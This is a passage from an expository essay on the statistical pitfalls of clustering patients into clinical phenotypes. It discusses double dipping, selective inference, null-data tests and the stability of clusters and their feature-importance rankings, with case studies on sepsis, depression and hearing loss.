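Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, ran almost the same experiment. They drew 200 values from a normal distribution, split them into two clusters with hierarchical clustering, and compared the clusters with a t-test, repeating the procedure 2,000 times. Because there were no real groups, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were far too small.

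### Ten variables and a different story each time

With one variable, the cut is always in the same place. With ten independent, normally distributed variables, the patients form a round cloud in ten dimensions, and a cut through the centre is about equally good in any direction. The direction of the k-means cut depends on where the sample happens to be slightly stretched.

The importance ranking depends on that direction, because the scores for k-means follow the gaps between the cluster centres. A random direction in ten dimensions tilts more towards some variables than others. Typically the top variable has a gap of about one standard deviation between the two clusters, and the bottom variable has almost none. The bar chart would show one variable clearly ahead and a long tail of lower scores, although all ten variables are interchangeable. In a second sample from the same population,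 the same variable would have a 1 in 10 chance of coming first.

For each partition, a logistic regression trained on 160 of the 200 patients should assign roughly 95% of the other 40 to the right cluster, because the boundary is linear. Held-out fidelity would therefore be about as high for the first explanation as for the second, which contradicts it.

In data without groups, the silhouette is about 0.06 for ten independent variables and 0.55 for one. A silhouette therefore means little until the researcher knows what groupless data of the same shape would give.

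Correlation among real measurements makes the problem harder to notice. When measurements overlap, as lactate, pH and base deficit do, k-means splits nearly every sample in much the same way. The clusters and the ranking look reproducible because the same correlation recurs across samples, even when the patients form no distinct groups.

### Groups defined and tested on the same variables

The t-test assumes that the groups were formed without using the values being compared, as when a trial assigns patients at random. Two groups of 100 from the same population would then differ by more than 0.3 standard deviations in only about 3% of cases. K-means, however, uses those values to form the groups, putting the high ones in one group and the low ones in the other. Statisticians call using the same data to form groups and then test them "double dipping".

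Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that testing for cluster differences in fresh data does not by itself prevent false positives. They simulated 100 cases with no groups, clustered a training set, assigned the test cases to the clusters with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and tested for a difference between the clusters in the test cases only. Across 2,000 simulations, the p-values were far too small.

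The one-variable example shows why. A researcher who finds the cut at 0 in one hospital applies it to 200 patients from another. The patients above 0 again average 0.80 and those below average −0.80, so t is again about 19. The second hospital's patients were not used to choose the cut, but their own values still determined which group they were in. The same thing happens whenever a surrogate assigns new patients to phenotypes and the paper then compares the phenotypes on the same variables.

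Comparing the clusters on a variable left out of the clustering is better, but it does not test whether the population contains two groups. Suppose a second measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the clustered one. The two halves of the bell curve then differ by 0.8 standard deviations on the second measurement, with a t of about 6. This difference is real, because patients with high values on the first measurement tend to have higher values on the second, but it would exist even if there were only one group.

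### Selective inference

The ordinary test compares the observed gap with the gaps that arise by chance between any two groups. Gao and colleagues corrected this by comparing the observed gap only with gaps from datasets in which the algorithm would have produced the same two clusters. This approach is called selective inference because it accounts for the hypothesis having been chosen using the same data.

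1. Measure the distance between the two cluster centres.
2. Slide the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres, leaving all other patients where they are.
3. At each distance, check whether the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
4. Among the distances that pass this check, calculate how probable it is that chance alone would give one at least as large as the observed distance.

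In the bell-curve example, suppose the two patients nearest the cut have values of −0.01 and 0.01. If the clusters slide together by more than 0.02 in total, these two patients cross over and k-means returns different clusters. The check therefore allows only gaps of 1.58 or more. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{P(\text{gap} \ge 1.60)}{P(\text{gap} \ge 1.58)} \approx 0.2$$

Both probabilities are tiny because chance differences between two groups of 100 have a standard deviation of only 0.14. But the algorithm could hardly have produced a smaller gap, so the observed gap is unsurprising.

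Gao and colleagues tried the method on blood cells of known type. They took 600 memory T cells, which as far as anyone knows are a single type, and split them into three clusters using the activity of 500 genes. The ordinary test gave p-values below $10^{-307}$ for all three pairs of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed 200 memory T cells with 200 B cells and 200 monocytes, the clusters matched the cell types almost exactly, and the selective p-values were all below $10^{-27}$. So the method can detect real groups, at least when they are as distinct as these.

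The selective test can also miss visible groups. In a dataset of penguins measured by bill and flipper length, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the ordinary test). But it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species. The observed distances were close to the smallest that would have preserved the clusters, where the test has little power, so a large selective p-value is weak evidence that the groups don't exist.

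Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the method to k-means. A huge number of different sequences of steps can produce the same final clusters, so to keep the computation manageable they compare the data only with datasets that give identical assignments in every round of the algorithm. This keeps the false-positive rate correct but tends to reduce power. The calculation also covers only a single run with a fixed k. Many clinical studies keep the best of 100 runs or use an index to choose k, and the published p-value doesn't account for those choices.

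### Testing one variable at a time

Doctors reading an importance ranking care about individual variables, and two groups of researchers have adapted the test to examine one variable at a time. Hivert and colleagues move the clusters along that variable only. Their basic test is very weak when a third cluster lies between the two being compared, because the outer clusters can hardly move closer without disturbing the middle one. They therefore also offer a version that tests each pair of neighbouring clusters from one outer cluster to the other and combines the p-values.

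*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) allows the variables to be correlated, which suits laboratory data better. In its simulation, two real groups differed on the first and last of ten variables, and every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.4. After k-means, ordinary tests produced far too many small p-values for variables in between, on which the groups did not differ, while the selective test gave p-values in line with chance. A surrogate trained on the same clusters could well have ranked some of those variables highly.

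All these tests for differences in means assume normally distributed values and a known amount of random variation. Few clinical tables satisfy either condition, because yes/no diagnoses aren't normal and the variation has to be estimated. If researchers estimate it within the clusters, the bell-curve example gives a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 1, which brings the false positives back. If they estimate it over all patients, real groups inflate it. Two groups centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a combined standard deviation of about 3.2, so the test loses power when the groups are real. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem for the T cells by estimating the variation from 9,303 others that they had left out of the clustering, but hospitals rarely have that many additional patients.

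Hivert and colleagues' third approach tests whether a variable's distribution has more than one peak, instead of comparing means. A single normal distribution has one peak, however the algorithm divides it. But two equally large normal groups also form a single peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart, so this test will also miss moderately separated groups.

### Running the whole procedure on data without groups

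A more practical control, which needs no special theory, is to generate null data that resemble the real data but contain no groups, and run the same analysis on them.

1. Estimate the correlations between the variables in the real table.
2. Draw the same number of artificial patients from a single distribution with those correlations.
3. Repeat every step of the study on them, including scaling, selecting variables, choosing k, clustering, training the surrogate and scoring the variables.
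4. Do this several hundred times and record the silhouette, the fidelity and the highest importance score each time.
5. Compare the real results with these.

If 49 of 999 null datasets have a silhouette at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.05. Comparing the surrogate's accuracy and importance scores with those from null data is just as useful. If surrogates reach 95% accuracy on null data, then 96% on the real data doesn't support the clusters, and neither does a top variable that scores no higher than the top variables in the null datasets. Clinical papers that do use null data tend to compare only the silhouette and similar indices, and leave out the surrogate's accuracy and top importance score, the two numbers that readers of a surrogate study see most prominently.

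Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) show why it matters to repeat every step in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*. In a sample of 187 people with depression or anxiety, they followed the method of a well-known 2017 study by Drysdale and colleagues, which reported four biological subtypes of depression from brain scans. The method selects the brain connections that correlate best with symptoms (150 of 37,675 here), combines them into a few axes that match the symptoms as closely as possible, and clusters the patients on two of these axes.

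The matched brain and symptom axes had correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. When Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients and repeated the selection and the matching, correlations that high were common (p = 0.64 for the first). In the unshuffled data, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.07 in patients held out from the fitting.

The clustering did no better. Three clusters gave the best silhouette, 0.34, but samples of 187 from a single normal distribution with the same correlation structure often scored as high (p = 0.19). Dinga and colleagues concluded that the original evidence was insufficient, but did not say that the subtypes don't exist. Their patients were less ill than those in the 2017 study, who all had treatment-resistant depression, so the failure to find clusters here doesn't settle whether the 2017 patients formed them.

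The comparison with null data can also be used to choose the number of clusters, k. Hennig and Lin (2018), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, recommend the k at which the index on the real data exceeds its average on null data by the most standard deviations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the silhouette is 0.30 for two clusters and 0.22 for four, while the null data average 0.28 and 0.14, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The silhouette is higher for two clusters, but this rule selects four, because the silhouette for four clusters is 4 standard deviations above its null average and the silhouette for two is only 1 above.

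### Choosing the null data

The result depends on what the null data preserve. In *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis*, Beijers, van Loo and colleagues (2022) chose null values at random for each variable separately, which removes all correlations. A long, thin cloud of correlated values gives a higher silhouette than a round one, so real data can score higher than this kind of null data without containing any groups.

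Researchers clustered 688 patients with depression on 31 blood proteins in 1,200 ways, varying the algorithm, the distance measure and the index used to choose the number of clusters. They found about as many clusters as they did in 500 null datasets. The results depended heavily on the algorithm. Three kinds of hierarchical clustering always produced a single cluster, but k-means did so in only 5 of 150 analyses, so a team that ran only k-means would almost certainly have reported subtypes.

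A comparison with null data is fairer when the null data keep the correlations between features. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* did this for 801 patients and 41 measures of brain activity and connectivity. Its six clusters beat the normal null data (p = 0.016), and beat a version with shuffled scores by a wider margin (p < 0.0001), so the data are unlikely to have come from a single normal distribution. But the clusters' average silhouette was only 0.065, which means they are poorly separated and a doctor would find many patients hard to place.

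Rejecting a normal distribution also does not show that there are groups, because a single population can have a skewed distribution. An exponential distribution has one peak at 0 and a long right tail, similar to many laboratory values. K-means with k = 2 splits off the tail as a "severe" cluster of about 20% of patients, and the silhouette is about 0.67. Normal null data would give 0.55, so with a few hundred patients the test result would usually be significant.

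This could matter for *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how long 272 patients with depression needed to see a moving pattern before they could tell its direction, and how much this varied. K-means produced a cluster of 67 patients with poor motion perception and one of 205 whose results were in the healthy range. The two-cluster solution did better than both normal and shuffled null data, and it reappeared in a second sample of 63. That is more checking than most studies do. But times like these often have a long right tail, and k-means would put close to a quarter of patients in a separate cluster even if they all came from one skewed distribution. Skewed null data would have been a harder test.

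Hennig and Lin argue for this kind of tailoring. Their null models keep whatever structure the researcher doesn't regard as clustering. One of their examples groups patients by their methadone doses over 180 days. A patient's dose on one day resembles the dose the day before, so null data that ignored this would make the test too likely to find clusters. For an ordinary hospital table, a reasonable method is to draw correlated normal values and convert them to the observed distribution of each variable, which preserves skew and yes/no variables. However, a variable with two real peaks also keeps them in the null data, so the test can no longer detect groups that show up in that variable alone.

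No ready-made software exists for the general case. Another weakness, which Hennig and Lin acknowledge, is that the null data come from one fitted model. A different model without groups might fit the patients equally well and produce higher silhouettes, in which case the p-value is too small.

### The dispute over null models

In *Identifying and validating subtypes within major psychiatric disorders*, Chang, Womer and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to compress brain scans of psychiatric patients and divided the patients into two subtypes. In *Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes*, Winter and Hahn (2022) objected that the study did not test whether the clusters existed. The study reported a robustness score above 0.8 for agreement between repeated runs, but Winter and Hahn pointed out that data without clusters might score similarly. They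 asked for a comparison with null data drawn from a single normal distribution.

Three members of the original team, Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2022), reply in *Response to: Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes* that a null model presupposes a definition of a cluster, and that no universal definition exists. They quote a description of a cluster as "a subjective entity that is in the eye of the beholder". The procedure that Winter and Hahn recommended defines a cluster as data from one normal distribution, which Zhang, Wang and Zhang call an unjustified assumption. They argue that clusters should be validated on other kinds of data, and cite differences between their subtypes in cortical thickness, white matter, genetic risk and gene expression.

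They are right that there's no universal null model, and the exponential example shows how misleading a normal null model can be. Hennig and Lin start from the same premise, that the meaning of a cluster depends on the application, but reach the opposite conclusion. Researchers who know what they mean by a cluster can also describe and simulate data without one. They have already committed to a meaning by choosing the silhouette or another index. If they can't say what data without subtypes would look like, they have weak grounds for claiming to have found subtypes.

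The evidence from other kinds of data is valuable because it suggests that the brain measure is medically relevant. But, as Winter and Hahn also say, it doesn't show that the subtypes exist. Two halves of a continuum would differ on anything related to it, as the correlated measurement above showed.

The reply's weakest claim is that overfitting and generalisation don't apply to clustering because there are no correct labels to predict. Dinga and colleagues' method had no cluster labels to predict either, yet its correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.07 in held-out patients. A network that compresses brain scans can overfit its sample in the same way, and testing it on held-out scans would show this.

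### Useful cuts through a continuum

An arbitrary division can still be useful. Hennig and Lin describe the possibility that social classes are an artificial but potentially useful partition of a population without clear boundaries. Medicine has many such partitions. For example, blood pressure varies continuously, but doctors still need a threshold for treating hypertension.

For that purpose, though, k-means puts the cut in an awkward place. It splits a bell curve through the middle, where patients are most crowded, so about 8% of all patients lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the cut and could easily switch clusters. K-means also places the cut without information about treatment, whereas researchers can revise a severity threshold as they learn who benefits, as Dinga and colleagues note for hypertension.

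For prediction, the original measurements are usually better than the clusters. Dinga and colleagues describe a patient near the border between two subtypes whose predicted chance of responding to treatment would jump from 80% to 20% after a tiny change in the scan. If the true chance varies smoothly, a model that uses the measurements directly avoids this jump. It also keeps more information, because splitting a normally distributed predictor at its median loses about 36% of the variation in outcome that it could explain.

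If a clinic applies such a division through a short surrogate tree, it should name each group after the tree's rule. A colleague can see from "lactate above 2" how a patient was assigned to the group, while "metabolic phenotype" suggests that the group existed before the data were divided.

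## Instability of clusters and of their explanations

Even when clusters divide a continuum for practical purposes, their boundaries have to fall in roughly the same place each time the analysis is repeated. Otherwise the groups in a later treatment protocol will contain different patients from those in the original paper. The importance ranking will change too, because it describes whichever partition the surrogate learned. Measured stability depends on what the researchers vary, and they can report excellent stability by varying very little.

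### Six layers that can change

| Layer | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Sample | Other patients from the same hospital, or from another one |
| Preprocessing | Standardisation instead of min-max scaling, or a few columns fewer |
| Number of clusters | k = 5 instead of k = 4 |
| Algorithm and seed | K-medoids instead of k-means, or new starting centres |
| Surrogate | A random forest instead of boosted trees, or another training split |
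| Attribution | Split gain instead of SHAP values, or another rule for filling in unknown values |

A change in one row of this table affects the rows below it but not those above. If a new random seed moves a fifth of the patients to other clusters, the surrogate learns different labels and its feature-importance scores change too. Switching between SHAP values and split gain changes the scores but leaves every patient in the same cluster.

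Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured several of these layers of instability on public benchmark datasets ranging from frog calls to tumour genes. K-means and k-means++, which differ only in how they pick the starting centres, had an average ARI of 0.81 with each other, while most pairs of different clustering methods had an ARI of about 0.5. For clustering, the study used datasets whose known classes the algorithms could at least partly recover, so agreement will probably be lower on hospital tables.

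### Resampling only the surrogate

Researchers can check an importance ranking with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from their dataset, with replacement, until they have a sample of the original size. Some patients appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all. They refit the classifier on the sample, recompute the scores, and repeat this many times to see how often each variable ranks near the top.

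If every patient keeps the cluster label from the original analysis, as in the aortic injury study, only the surrogate and its feature-importance scores can vary. With the ten interchangeable variables from the previous section, nearly every refitted surrogate would rank the same variable first, because the fixed labels preserve the chance direction in which the original clustering split the patients.

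The fixed-label bootstrap can still show whether the surrogate gives high importance to lactate in one run and to pH in the next, though it shows only that. Gan and colleagues found that this kind of instability can be a serious problem on its own. They trained classifiers on known classes instead of cluster labels, used 100 random training sets per dataset, and compared the top-ranked variables. The rankings were less stable than the predictions, and the more accurate methods did not have more stable rankings. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 on a measure of overlap between lists of top-ranked variables, while every other method scored below 0.3. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that the surrogate's ranking would stay the same with a different training split, let alone a different clustering.

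### Repeating the whole procedure

To test all the layers that depend on the data, researchers have to resample the patients first and then redo everything that follows.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of patients.
2. Repeat the preprocessing on that sample, including the selection of variables, the filling in of missing values and the scaling.
3. Cluster the sample from new starting centres. If the data determined k in the original study, choose k again.
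4. Match each original cluster to the new cluster that overlaps with it most, counting only patients who are in the sample.
5. Train the surrogate on the new labels. Keep all copies of a patient on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the test will include patients the model has already seen.
6. Score the variables for each new cluster and record their ranks under the original cluster it matches.
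7. Repeat this at least 100 times and report, for each variable, the range of ranks that covers 95% of the runs.

The following invented results show what the last step could look like for one cluster in a study with 25 variables.

| Variable | Published rank | 95% of runs, labels fixed | 95% of runs, whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 1 | 1–4 |
| Creatinine | 2 | 2–3 | 1–14 |
| Temperature | 3 | 2–4 | 2–19 |

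A reader could trust that lactate matters for this cluster whenever the algorithm finds the cluster. Almost any variable could have ranked second or third, but the fixed-label column does not show this.

In some runs an original cluster will have no real counterpart, and the ranks from those runs describe a different group of patients. Leaving these runs out makes the ranking look steadier than it is, so a study should report how many there were alongside the range of ranks. Two original clusters can also match the same new cluster, which usually means the algorithm has merged them.

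Some researchers draw random subsamples, typically 80% of the patients, instead of bootstrap samples. This avoids duplicate patients but is a mild test, since two such subsamples share about 80% of their patients. Neither kind of resampling can reproduce the ways in which data from another hospital would differ.

### The Jaccard index and its thresholds

The matching in step 4 normally uses the Jaccard index (shared patients divided by all patients in either group). Suppose a cluster has 100 members, of whom 63 are in the bootstrap sample. The most similar new cluster has 70 distinct patients, and 50 of them are among those 63. The index is

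$$J = \frac{50}{63 + 70 - 50} = 0.60$$

The Jaccard index J is lower than most people would guess from the overlap between two groups. If the groups are the same size and share a fraction f of their members, J is f/(2 − f), so groups that share three quarters of their members score only 0.60.

The usual thresholds come from Hennig, who wrote a widely available program for this test. According to R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, they apply to the mean over many bootstrap samples.

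| Mean Jaccard index | Shared members if the groups are equally large | Customary reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 92% or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 | 86% | Minimum for a valid, stable cluster |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 75% to 86% | A pattern may exist, but exactly who belongs to it is highly doubtful |
| Below 0.60 | Below 75% | Not to be trusted |
| 0.50 or less | 67% or less | In a single run, the cluster counts as dissolved |

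Only the 0.5 threshold has some theoretical justification, and the others are rules of thumb. The thresholds also ignore cluster size. A cluster containing 90% of the patients has a Jaccard index of about 0.82 with a random group of the same size, so it would pass as stable whatever the algorithm did.

A high index doesn't show that the partition is right, either. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three clusters, two of them close together. On any reasonably large sample, k-means with k = 2 separates the distant cluster from the other two, so the partition is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. This is a problem for the popular method of choosing k by taking the most stable partition; von Luxburg (2010) reviews theoretical papers on this method in *Clustering stability*. Data without any groups can also give stable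 partitions if the variables are correlated.

### Stable across seeds, unstable across samples

Dimitrov, Lilaonitkul and Mehta (2026), in *Identification of sensorineural hearing loss subtypes using unsupervised machine learning*, separately tested how the random seed and the sample affected their clusters. They used 109,854 audiograms, which record the quietest sound a person can hear at each pitch, from 54,927 patients at a London hospital. They clustered these with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and chose nine clusters.

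Across 21 random starts, all nine clusters had high Jaccard scores. Across bootstrap samples, eight of them scored between 0.59 and 0.69, and only the cluster with normal hearing scored above 0.75. Testing only random starts would therefore have made all nine look stable. The low bootstrap scores are hard to reconcile with the scores above 0.8 on random halves of the dataset, because a bootstrap sample contains more distinct audiograms than a half does.

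An American study had applied the same kind of model to 132,504 audiograms and found ten clusters. Dimitrov and colleagues compared the average curves by eye and could match seven of them with their own. One of the unmatched American clusters had the 4 kHz notch typical of early noise damage. The London data contained 10,580 audiograms with such a notch, but the model spread them across several clusters. A pattern that clinicians know well and that appears in thousands of audiograms may therefore not get its own cluster.

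### Stable in subsamples, different under another method

*Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* (2026) is unusually informative because it reports tests of several layers of the analysis. Acute compartment syndrome is a buildup of pressure inside a muscle compartment that cuts off its blood supply. The researchers clustered 1,088 patients on 115 variables with k-medoids, which works like k-means but uses an actual patient as the centre of each cluster. They chose five clusters of 111 to 465 patients each.

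| What changed | Agreement with the main partition (ARI) |
|---|---|
| 30 random subsamples of 80% of the patients | 0.766 (median) |
| K-medoids with Euclidean distance | 0.293 |
| Three treatment variables left out | 0.203 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.003 |

The median Jaccard index for the five phenotypes across the subsamples was 0.762, just over the customary threshold for stability. But the subsamples all used the same algorithm, distance and variables, and changing any one of these produced a mostly different partition.

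The value for hierarchical clustering looks the worst, but it may be the least informative. The researchers used average linkage, which can leave nearly everyone in one large cluster and split off a few unusual patients. Such a partition has an ARI near 0 with almost any other, even a good one. The result for Euclidean distance is harder to dismiss, because the algorithm is from the same family and only the definition of similarity changed.

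Much of this fragility comes from weak separation between the clusters. The silhouette of 0.070 means that patients are, on average, only about 7% closer to the members of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster. The three treatment variables (early transfusion, glucocorticoid use and fluid resuscitation) make up less than 3% of the columns, but they probably account for a larger share of the distance, because min-max scaling gives yes/no variables extra weight. With such small differences, removing variables that contribute a few per cent of the distance can move a large share of the patients to another cluster.

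The researchers reported all of this themselves and called the phenotypes exploratory patterns. They also acknowledge that k = 6, with a median ARI of 0.793, was more stable than k = 5. They kept five clusters as a compromise between detail, size and interpretability.

The researchers didn't compute an importance ranking for these five clusters; their SHAP values explain models that predict muscle necrosis and amputation. A surrogate classifier could probably reproduce the main partition well, and another could reproduce the Euclidean one about equally well. Their rankings would then describe two different divisions of the same patients, and neither would show which division to prefer. I would treat such a ranking as documentation of one analysis, useful for spotting, for example, that the treatment variables drive the partition. It could become evidence about compartment syndrome only for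 variables that stay near the top across all the defensible partitions.

*A reproducible symptom-based computational phenotyping framework for longitudinal fibromyalgia analysis* (Felix-Gonzalez, Gomez-Arguelles and Maestu-Unturbe, 2026) reports the same contrast with far fewer variables. It used k-means to divide 268 people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, into three clusters based on five symptom scores. The mean Jaccard index over 100 bootstrap samples was 0.776, but a k-medoids partition had an ARI of only 0.19 with the original. The mildest and most severe clusters were the most stable, while patients in the middle cluster moved into the neighbouring ones. Both methods produced clusters ordered from mild to severe, but so would any sensible method if it divided a continuum into three.

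The most stable cluster, with an index of 0.826, owes much of its stability to the fatigue question, which has four possible answers, from 0 to 3. Nearly everyone in the severe cluster scored 3, and nearly everyone in the middle cluster scored 2. A bootstrap sample can hardly move a boundary between 2 and 3, because no answer lies between them. Rerunning the saved k-means model gave an ARI of 0.76. The researchers describe this as high technical reproducibility, but an exact repeat on the same patients should give 1.

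### One hundred clusterings and one explanation

Castela Forte, Yeshmagambetova and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and characterizing high-risk clusters in a heterogeneous ICU population*, had the material to properly analyse how stable an explanation is. They studied 743 intensive care patients at a Dutch hospital, using data on their other illnesses, examination findings and 40 laboratory values measured at least daily. K-means and hierarchical clustering put around 90% of the patients in one cluster. Deep embedded clustering, a neural-network method, gave more evenly sized groups, and six clusters were the most stable choice.

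They then trained boosted trees to predict cluster membership for each of 100 clustering configurations, and computed SHAP values on the run with the highest accuracy. The surrogate reached 83% accuracy in cross-validation, and its recall ranged from 64% to 90% across clusters.

If the reported accuracy comes from the run selected as most accurate, it is likely to be somewhat too high, because chance helps determine which run scores best. For example, if 100 surrogates all had a true accuracy of 80%, and their chance errors on 743 patients were independent, the best of them would score about 84%.

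Choosing a run by accuracy also affects the explanation. Trees can copy a partition more easily when it depends on a few variables with clear cut-offs than when it depends slightly on each of dozens of variables. Choosing by accuracy therefore favours simpler partitions, whose SHAP plots tend to show a few dominant variables, even if most of the 100 runs produced something more diffuse. The selected run may be typical, but its accuracy is not evidence of that.

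The partition with the highest average ARI against the other 99 would have been a better choice, since it lies closest to the consensus. Better still, the researchers could have computed SHAP values for all 100 surrogates, which they had already trained, and reported how much each variable's rank varied. In cluster 1, for example, high alkaline phosphatase, gamma-GT and bilirubin, all liver-related blood values, pushed the surrogate's prediction towards membership. That cluster has only 68 patients, so it would be useful to know in how many runs those three variables ranked highest.

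Castela Forte and colleagues warn that the variables SHAP identified may not be the ones the neural network relied on. That caveat covers a possible mismatch between the surrogate and one clustering. The differences among the 100 clusterings are a separate source of uncertainty that the published ranking doesn't include.

### The sepsis phenotypes at three other sites

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2019, Seymour and colleagues published four sepsis phenotypes from a project called SENECA, using 29 routine variables from American emergency patients. There were 20,189 patients in the group from which they derived the clusters. *The Omics Complexity in Sepsis* summarises the four:

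- Alpha patients had the fewest abnormal laboratory results.
- Beta patients were older, with more chronic illness and kidney problems.
- Gamma patients had the most inflammation and the most lung trouble.
- Delta patients had liver dysfunction and were the most likely to go into shock.

Mortality within 28 days rose from 5% in the alpha group to 40% in the delta group.

The phenotypes soon gained support. Seymour and colleagues had tested them in further cohorts and in clinical trials. *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes* (Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) assigned 549 new patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals to the four types. An analysis of the ProCESS trial, *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data*, found a strongly inflamed group that resembled the delta type in lactate, bilirubin, platelets and poor outcomes.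 A later trial protocol, *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, described the phenotypes as "previously validated" in six studies with more than 60,000 patients.

*Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (2026) applied the SENECA criteria to 48,246 patient encounters in Stockholm (30,865), Oxford (15,575) and Oslo (1,806). At each site, the study repeated the original procedure as closely as possible, using 11 versions of the dataset to allow for missing values and k-means fixed at four clusters. It then gave every patient two labels, one from the nearest SENECA cluster centre and one from the site's own clustering.

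The two labels agreed poorly, with an ARI of 0.21 in Stockholm, 0.26 in Oxford and 0.27 in Oslo. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32, 0.40 and 0.37 at the same sites. The researchers had already renumbered each site's clusters to match the SENECA types as closely as possible, so different numbering doesn't explain the poor agreement.

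Agreement between sites varied. When the researchers labelled the Stockholm patients using cluster centres from the other sites, Oxford's centres reproduced Stockholm's own partition with an ARI of 0.57, compared with 0.32 for Oslo's and 0.30 for SENECA's. All four sets of centres agreed on the corresponding cluster for 41% of patients.

An explanation of the fourth phenotype would also have depended on the hospital. In SENECA, the fourth phenotype, delta, was marked by low blood pressure, high lactate and abnormal liver enzymes. Stockholm's and Oxford's own fourth clusters had liver dysfunction and high lactate, while Oslo's fourth cluster was made up of younger patients with reduced consciousness. The researchers checked these descriptions by correlating each variable with cluster membership, a simple way to rank importance without a surrogate classifier.

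The SENECA types still separated patients by risk at the new sites, although less clearly than in the original data. The table shows in-hospital deaths within 28 days, by type.

| Type | SENECA | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Beta | 5% | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| Gamma | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| Delta | 32% | 33% | 21% | 44% |

The earlier support and the 2026 result conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. Demerle and colleagues assigned each patient to the type with the nearest published cluster centre. The resulting groups will resemble the originals because patients were assigned by their similarity to them. This method can show that the types predict outcomes, as they do here to some extent, but testing whether the same groups form again requires clustering the new patients from scratch.

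The replication also has weaknesses. The researchers had to substitute the percentage of neutrophils for the percentage of bands, which are immature neutrophils, and the Oslo data lacked three variables. SENECA's patients had much lower average consciousness scores (11.4 versus 14) and higher blood oxygen. Each site also standardised its data separately, so the same blood pressure could count as low at one hospital and average at another. Because the sample and the preprocessing changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

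Even the differences in mortality risk between clusters can shrink in a new cohort. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* applied the SENECA types to a large German-led trial and found early mortality of 20.8% in the alpha group, against 5% to 16% in the original cohorts. Long-term mortality no longer differed between the four types.

### Leaving out one patient

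In their re-analysis of the depression biotypes, Dinga and colleagues selected brain connections, matched them to symptom axes and clustered the patients. They repeated all three steps 187 times, each time leaving out a different one of their 187 patients. Both the contribution of individual symptoms to the axes and the cluster assignments changed dramatically between runs, and they considered the result too unstable to describe the clusters' symptoms.

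This sensitivity is unsurprising because there are only about 1.3 patients per variable, and textbooks recommend between 10 and 42 for this kind of analysis. Removing one patient slightly changes thousands of correlations, so a different set of 150 connections is selected and the axes change too.

Drysdale and colleagues had tested stability in the original 2017 study, but they resampled the patients only after selecting the connections and computing the axes. This is the fixed-label problem one stage earlier in the analysis, because they did not repeat the steps most likely to vary. Their better evidence came from 92 further patients, whom a classifier assigned to biotypes from their brain scans alone. The resulting groups had symptom profiles similar to the original ones. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence that the scans and the symptoms are related, but not that the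 relationship takes the form of four types.

Later work hasn't settled the number of depression subtypes. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a review, lists brain-imaging studies that found two, three and four. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three in each of two datasets, using a new algorithm that sets the number automatically. The agreement between datasets is encouraging, but both results come from the same algorithm, and the compartment syndrome data show how much clusters can depend on the choice of algorithm.

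*Functional connectivity subtypes associate robustly with ASD diagnosis*, an autism study, found that the average brain pattern of each subtype held up when the researchers perturbed the data, but the assignment of individual people to subtypes did not. A surrogate trained on such labels might rank features fairly consistently for a subtype as a whole. Its explanation of why one person belongs to that subtype would be much less reliable, because another clustering run might assign that person to a different one.

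### How often researchers test stability

Stability tests used to be rare. *Challenges of Clustering Multimodal Clinical Data* (Horne, Tibble and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 63 studies from 2008 to 2019 that had clustered asthma patients. Only 11 (17%) tested whether the clusters were stable, mostly by leaving out patients one at a time, repeating the analysis on a random subset, or bootstrapping. There were also 24 broader checks, such as trying a different method or a second cohort, and 30 studies did at least one check of either kind. Nine of the 30 didn't report what they found, and others wrote little more than that the clusters were stable. The typical study had 195 patients and 12 variables, so its clusters could easily have been unstable.

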